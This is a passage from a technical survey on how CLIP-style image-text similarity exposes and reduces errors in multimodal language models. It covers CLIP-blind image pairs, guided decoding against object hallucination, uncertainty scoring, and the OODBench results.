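Some recent models don't use CLIP. Among the eight open models whose encoders *OODBench* lists, LLaVA-NeXt still uses CLIP's ViT-L/14, two DeepSeek-VL models use versions of SigLIP, and InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL use their developers' own Vision Transformers. The newest of the eight, Qwen2.5-VL, dates from early 2025. Like CLIP, SigLIP is trained to match images with captions, so it may lose similar details.

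### Image pairs that CLIP embeds almost alike

If the encoder drops a visual detail, the language model can only guess it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for such details by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. It searched ImageNet and a large web collection for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. One such pair might show the same kind of dog facing left in one image and right in the other.

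A cosine of 0.95 doesn't prove that CLIP confuses the two pictures. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their embeddings and $t_1$ and $t_2$ those of the matching texts. Adding up the leads of the right text on both pictures gives

$$(x_1 \cdot t_1 - x_1 \cdot t_2) + (x_2 \cdot t_2 - x_2 \cdot t_1) = (x_1 - x_2)\cdot(t_1 - t_2) \le \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert\,\lVert t_1 - t_2 \rVert$$

If the embeddings of two pictures have a cosine of 0.95, the length of their difference is 0.32. For two texts with a cosine of 0.98, that length is 0.20. A picture's lead is its cosine with the matching text minus its cosine with the other text, and the two pictures' leads add up to at most the product of the two lengths, 0.063. Split evenly, that is 0.032 for each picture, enough for a confidence of 96%. The high cosine between the pictures therefore limits how well CLIP can separate them, but finding out whether CLIP does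 separate them requires a test with texts.

For 150 of these pairs, the researchers wrote 300 simple questions about the visible difference, such as which way a dog is facing, and named the test MMVP. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the question correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that level, and LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Bard scored below it.

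A model can do worse than guessing if it gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, because the right answers differ and getting only one right earns no credit. GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people, although the gap is slightly exaggerated because the human figure counts single questions rather than pairs.

The researchers also tested CLIP-type models on their own, with 15 pairs of pictures for each of nine kinds of visual detail. To solve a pair, a model had to match both pictures with the right texts. The table gives the share of pairs solved.

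| Kind of detail | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | SigLIP, SO400M | DFN, ViT-H/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orientation | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Counting | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Position and relations | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Text in the image | 6.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average of all nine | 19.3% | 37.8% | 39.3% |

Larger and later models did clearly better on average, but even they solved few of the pairs about orientation, position or text. One pair is worth 6.7 points, so small differences between the models mean little. ImageNet accuracy predicted these scores poorly. EVA01, with 78.5% on ImageNet, averaged 23.0% on the pairs, while a SigLIP model with 82.0% on ImageNet averaged 37.8%.

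To test whether multimodal language models inherit these weaknesses, the researchers compared their scores with CLIP's on each kind of detail. The correlation was above 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both contain CLIP's encoder. But with only nine kinds of detail, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some details, such as orientation, may also be hard for any model, whatever its encoder.

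Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence that the choice of features accounts for some of the errors. When LLaVA was retrained with a weighted mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 features, its MMVP score rose with the share of DINOv2, up to a share of 75%. But LLaVA also became worse at following instructions, and much worse at a share of 87.5%. Keeping the patch vectors of both encoders and alternating them in the sequence improved the MMVP score without this loss.

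Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built a related test, VHTest. They looked for pairs of COCO images with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in CLIP and at most 0.55 in DINOv2, took the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, and wrote 800 questions of eight kinds. GPT-4V answered 74.5% of them correctly, including every question about shape but only 28% of those about orientation. CLIP-blind pairs are therefore hard mainly when the question is about the detail that CLIP loses.

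Huang and colleagues then asked GPT-4V to describe the kinds of picture that lead to errors, and had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw new pictures from the descriptions. On 1,200 open questions about these pictures, GPT-4V was right 38.3% of the time, LLaVA-1.5 22.9% and MiniGPT-v2 7.5%. These low scores don't reflect ordinary use, because the pictures were designed to cause errors. The errors also don't all come from CLIP. GPT-4V's accuracy on shape fell from 100% to 48.7%, but the original pairs contained no shape errors, so the researchers had to base that category's descriptions on made-up mistakes.

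Training on such questions can help. After LLaVA-1.5 was trained on 80% of VHTest, its accuracy on the held-out position questions rose from 33.3% to 53.3% (from 10 to 16 of 30). If the encoder stayed frozen, as it usually does when LLaVA is trained, its features already contained some of the information needed to answer, and the language model had failed to use it.

The multimodal models in both tests date from 2023 and early 2024. The somewhat later models in OODBench still had difficulty counting, as the results below show.

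### Scoring sentences against the image

Multimodal models often mention objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. CLIP can help because its text encoder lets it compare a finished sentence with the image.

Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, asked three models for detailed descriptions of photographs and checked each sentence for objects that don't appear in the dataset's captions or labels. Later sentences were more likely to mention such objects, even when the researchers counted only the first such error in each description. Earlier mistakes therefore can't fully explain why errors are more common in later sentences.

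In one comparison, a sentence's cosine similarity with the image generally separated faulty sentences from correct ones better, as measured by AUROC, than the model's own likelihood, the average log probability of the words in the sentence. The likelihood became less useful in later sentences, while the cosine worked about equally well throughout. The likelihoods were also higher on COCO, which many of these models have trained on, than on photographs of objects that COCO lacks. A likelihood threshold set on familiar images would therefore not transfer to unfamiliar ones.

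Their method, CLIP-guided decoding, uses the cosine while the model is writing:

1. For each partial description kept so far, the model samples three possible next sentences.
2. Each extended description $c$ gets the score $F(c) = (1-\alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\bar{s}(c)$, where $f(c)$ is the average log probability of its words and $\bar{s}(c)$ the average cosine between its sentences and the image.
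3. The method keeps the three descriptions with the highest scores and repeats the first two steps until they are complete.
4. The description with the highest final score becomes the answer.

Deng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which gives the cosine nearly all the weight. Suppose the model generates two candidates: "A dog lies beside a cushion", with an average log probability of −0.25 and a cosine of 0.28, and "A dog lies beside a cat", with −0.20 and 0.25. The cat sentence is more likely under the model, but the method selects the cushion sentence because it scores 0.275 against 0.246. With the likelihood alone ($\alpha = 0$), the method did about as well as ordinary decoding.

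The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs. In ordinary decoding, the model always takes the most probable next word.

| Decoding | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of all objects mentioned | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 13.1% | 3.8 |
| Guided by SigLIP, keeping one description | 37.7% | 9.9% | 7.1 |
| Guided by SigLIP, keeping three | 29.7% | 8.1% | 19.1 |
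| Guided by LLaVA's own CLIP, keeping three | 32.8% | 8.8% | |

The method also reduced the share of faulty descriptions from 40.2% to 28.8% on photographs of objects outside COCO. The descriptions became slightly shorter, at 77 words instead of 80, and mentioned 79.0% of the objects in the picture instead of 81.3%, but these small drops can explain only a small part of the improvement. The main drawback is speed, since keeping three descriptions takes five times as long as ordinary decoding.

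The last row of the table shows that a checker doesn't need better vision than the model it checks. LLaVA's own image encoder, combined with the text encoder that LLaVA leaves out, achieved most of the improvement. Deng and colleagues suspect that training the language model to use the image features damaged part of what CLIP could recognise. Comparing the image with whole sentences may also help, because LLaVA never does this.

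### Checking one word at a time

Sampling many sentences is slow. In August 2026, Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, described a method that corrects single words and writes the description only once. At each step, it looks at the ten most probable next words and picks out those that WordNet lists as physical objects. If there are at least two, CLIP compares the image with "a photo of" plus each word. The method stretches or shrinks the cosines to cover the same range as the language model's logits, then mixes the two:

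$$z'_i = H\,\tilde{s}_i + (1-H)\,z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the language model's logit for word $i$, $\tilde{s}_i$ is the rescaled cosine, and $H$ is the entropy over the object words, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. CLIP's score gets more weight when the language model is less certain.

Suppose the language model gives "hoodie" a logit of 12.0 and "jacket" 11.6, while CLIP scores "jacket" higher. The language model gives the two words similar probabilities, so $H$ is 0.97. The method changes the logits to 11.99 for "jacket" and 11.61 for "hoodie", and outputs "jacket". If the original logits had been 12 for "hoodie" and 9 for "jacket", $H$ would be 0.28, and "hoodie" would remain ahead.

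With two object words, the one with the higher CLIP cosine is chosen unless the language model gives the other a probability of at least about 89%. The size of the cosine difference has no effect, because the rescaling always stretches the two cosines to the full range. A difference of 0.001, which could be an accident of wording, counts as much as one of 0.05.

Even so, in tests on COCO photographs the method lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 20.4% to 14.3% for LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 20.3% for MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 15.2% for mPLUG-Owl2. The best earlier method, which edits the model's weights, was only slightly worse for LLaVA-1.5, at 15.2%. The checker was CLIP's ViT-B/32, a smaller model than LLaVA's own encoder, which again suggests that comparing the image with text matters more than having a stronger image encoder.

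These figures can't be compared with those for CLIP-guided decoding, because ordinary decoding with LLaVA-1.5 gave 44.7% faulty descriptions in one study and 20.4% in the other. This difference is probably due to the length of the descriptions. Tamjidi and colleagues report that their method processes 0.59 images per second, compared with 0.72 for ordinary decoding. They measured this speed while tracking one candidate description at a time, but their main settings for LLaVA-1.5 track three, so the most accurate version is probably slower.

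The method can't correct a wrong colour or size, and Tamjidi and colleagues note that it helps little with yes-or-no questions, because the answers don't contain object names. Increasing the number of candidate words from ten to 50 raised LLaVA-1.5's error from 14.3% to 16.0%, since a longer list gives CLIP more chances to rank a wrong word above the right one.

### Combining embedding uncertainty with the spread of answers

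A user may want a warning about an answer instead of a corrected one. *FUSE*, from June 2026, combines an uncertainty estimate from CLIP's embeddings with one from the language model's answers. It uses LLaVA-1.5 and works as follows:

1. A Gaussian process turns CLIP's embeddings of the image and the question into distributions, like the probabilistic embeddings of the previous section. The wider they are, the higher the first estimate of uncertainty, $m_0$.
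2. LLaVA answers the question 50 times with some randomness.
3. The more the language model's internal representations of these answers differ, the higher the second estimate, $\hat{u}$.
4. The result is a weighted average of the two estimates:

$$m = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + \hat{u}\,n^2/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n^2/\tau^2}$$

$n$ is the number of answers, $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty of the first estimate, and $\tau/n$ is the uncertainty of the second. The final score adds a small margin for the remaining uncertainty in $m$.

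The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones on three sets of questions about images. The OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, and people wrote the AdVQA questions to mislead models.

| Source of the uncertainty score | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP embeddings only | 32.2% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| Spread of the answers only | 85.3% | 74.6% | 76.3% |
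| Both | 88.3% | 76.1% | 79.6% |

Nearly all the useful signal comes from the spread of the answers. The embeddings alone did much worse than chance, meaning LLaVA was more often right when they indicated more uncertainty. Reversing their ranking would give 77.0% on OK-VQA, slightly more than the combined score. But in the same experiment, embedding uncertainty correlated positively with error rates, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

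The formula also limits how much the embeddings can affect the score. With 50 answers, each represented by the 5,120 numbers of LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter version, $\tau/n$ is about 0.003, so the first estimate can shift the average noticeably only if $\sigma_0$ is about as small. The combined score did best in every comparison, with a calibration error of only about 4%, but this is weak evidence that CLIP's embeddings contribute to it. The model also has to generate 50 answers to every question.

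### What the similarity can't check

The similarity between image and text is least reliable for the details on which multimodal models most need help. In the test of CLIP-type models above, the best model in the table solved 40% of the counting pairs and 27% of the position pairs. A checker based on this similarity can't reliably tell "three lamps" from "two lamps". In a broader test of question answering, CLIP-guided decoding improved LLaVA's results on most skills but worsened them on spatial questions. Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to CLIP's poor handling of relations.

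Negation causes a similar problem. CLIP handles it poorly, which is why the detection methods described earlier train their negative prompts instead of writing them by hand. "There is no cat on the sofa" probably gets a fairly high cosine similarity with a picture of a cat on a sofa, because both involve a cat and a sofa.

A checker that shares the model's encoder misses the same visual differences, because two pictures with nearly the same embedding also have nearly the same cosine with any sentence. Guidance by LLaVA's own CLIP worked because invented objects are mostly errors about which things are present, and CLIP is good at recognising which things are present. It would do little to correct errors about which way a dog is facing. DINOv2 would distinguish the two directions, but it has no text encoder to compare a sentence with the picture.

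Finally, a softmax needs a list of alternatives, which a long free-text answer doesn't have. Both decoding methods avoid this problem by comparing candidates that the model generates. They can choose the best of nine sentences or ten words, but this doesn't show whether the best one is true. A fixed threshold on the cosine would be unreliable, because the cosine also depends on a sentence's length and specificity. CLIP's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, so an 80-word description has to be checked in pieces.

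### Objects that CLIP scores low

OODBench tests how multimodal models cope with difficult objects, using CLIP to find them. It takes photographs and street scenes from four datasets with labelled objects. CLIP and BLIP-2 each score every pair of image and object name, and flag a pair if its score is below 0.05 or if another name scores higher. Pairs that only one model flags form an easier group, and pairs that both flag form a harder one. The final test has about 40,000 questions.

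A car at the edge of a photograph of a dog can count as OOD in this test because the dog gets the higher score. This differs from OOD defined by a label list, since the car is in the picture and has an ordinary name. The test therefore measures whether models notice secondary or unusual-looking objects, not whether they reject unfamiliar ones.

For each pair, the model must answer whether the image contains the object and, separately, whether it does not. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

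| Model | Image encoder | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | CLIP | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | SigLIP and SAM | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | its own | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | its own | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | not listed | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

All ten models were much less accurate on the flagged pairs. InternVL2.5 lost 33 points, while LLaVA-NeXT, which uses CLIP's image encoder, lost 22, which suggests that the errors don't come mainly from a shared encoder. Scoring the pairs with two other image-text models instead of CLIP and BLIP-2 changed the accuracy of four multimodal models by no more than about two points. The objects are apparently hard for most models to notice, and a low CLIP score is a useful sign of this even for models that don't contain CLIP.

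The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. For pairs flagged by both models, LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" to only 41% of the questions whose right answer was "yes". Together with its precision of 73%, this implies that it answered "yes" to 15% of the questions whose right answer was "no". If all of these objects are in the pictures, it answered "no" in 59% of cases when asked whether the object was there, but "yes" in only 15% when asked whether it was missing. It must therefore have answered "no" to both questions for at least 44% of the objects. GPT-4o tended to answer "yes" instead, and must have done so to both questions for at least 12% of the objects.

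Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder pairs from 63.5% to 73.5% and InternVL2's from 59.1% to 69.3%, but on ordinary pairs it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.0% to 78.1% and LLaVA-NeXT's from 84.8% to 65.0%.

Counting objects was much harder than detecting them. On ordinary images, GPT-4o detected that an object was present in 94.8% of cases but gave the right number in 48.3%. On the harder images, the figures were 76.4% and 36.0%. Gemini counted best, with 58.4% correct on ordinary images and 42.8% on the harder ones.

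### Asking a multimodal model to reject images

A multimodal model could also serve as the detector itself. The simplest way is to ask, for each name on the label list, whether the image shows it, and to reject the image if every answer is "no". This method becomes unreliable on long lists. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of the names, independently of one another, it accepts 10% of unfamiliar images with ten names on the list and 63% with 100. It may also reject images of listed objects, since LLaVA-NeXT failed to confirm more than half of the objects in OODBench's harder group.

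Asking about the whole list in one question gives the model fewer chances to err than asking about each item separately, but a "yes" or "no" answer provides no score to set a threshold on. The probability of the word "yes" could serve as that score, though the user would have to calibrate it on images from the task and recalibrate it after changing the question.

The spread of repeated answers, as in FUSE, has a different weakness, because it reveals errors only when the model's answers vary. If the model mistakes a wolf for a dog, it may write "dog" 50 times out of 50, and the score will indicate high certainty.

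Using the model only to supply words hasn't worked well so far either, since ZOC with LLaVA as its captioner did much worse than MCM. For a system with a fixed list of classes, it is simpler to run a CLIP-based detector beside the language model. A system like LLaVA already computes most of the image embedding, so adding CLIP's last layers and the stored text embeddings takes very little extra computation. The detector would still confuse a fur seal with a sea lion, but the user could set its threshold on known images and know how often it errs.
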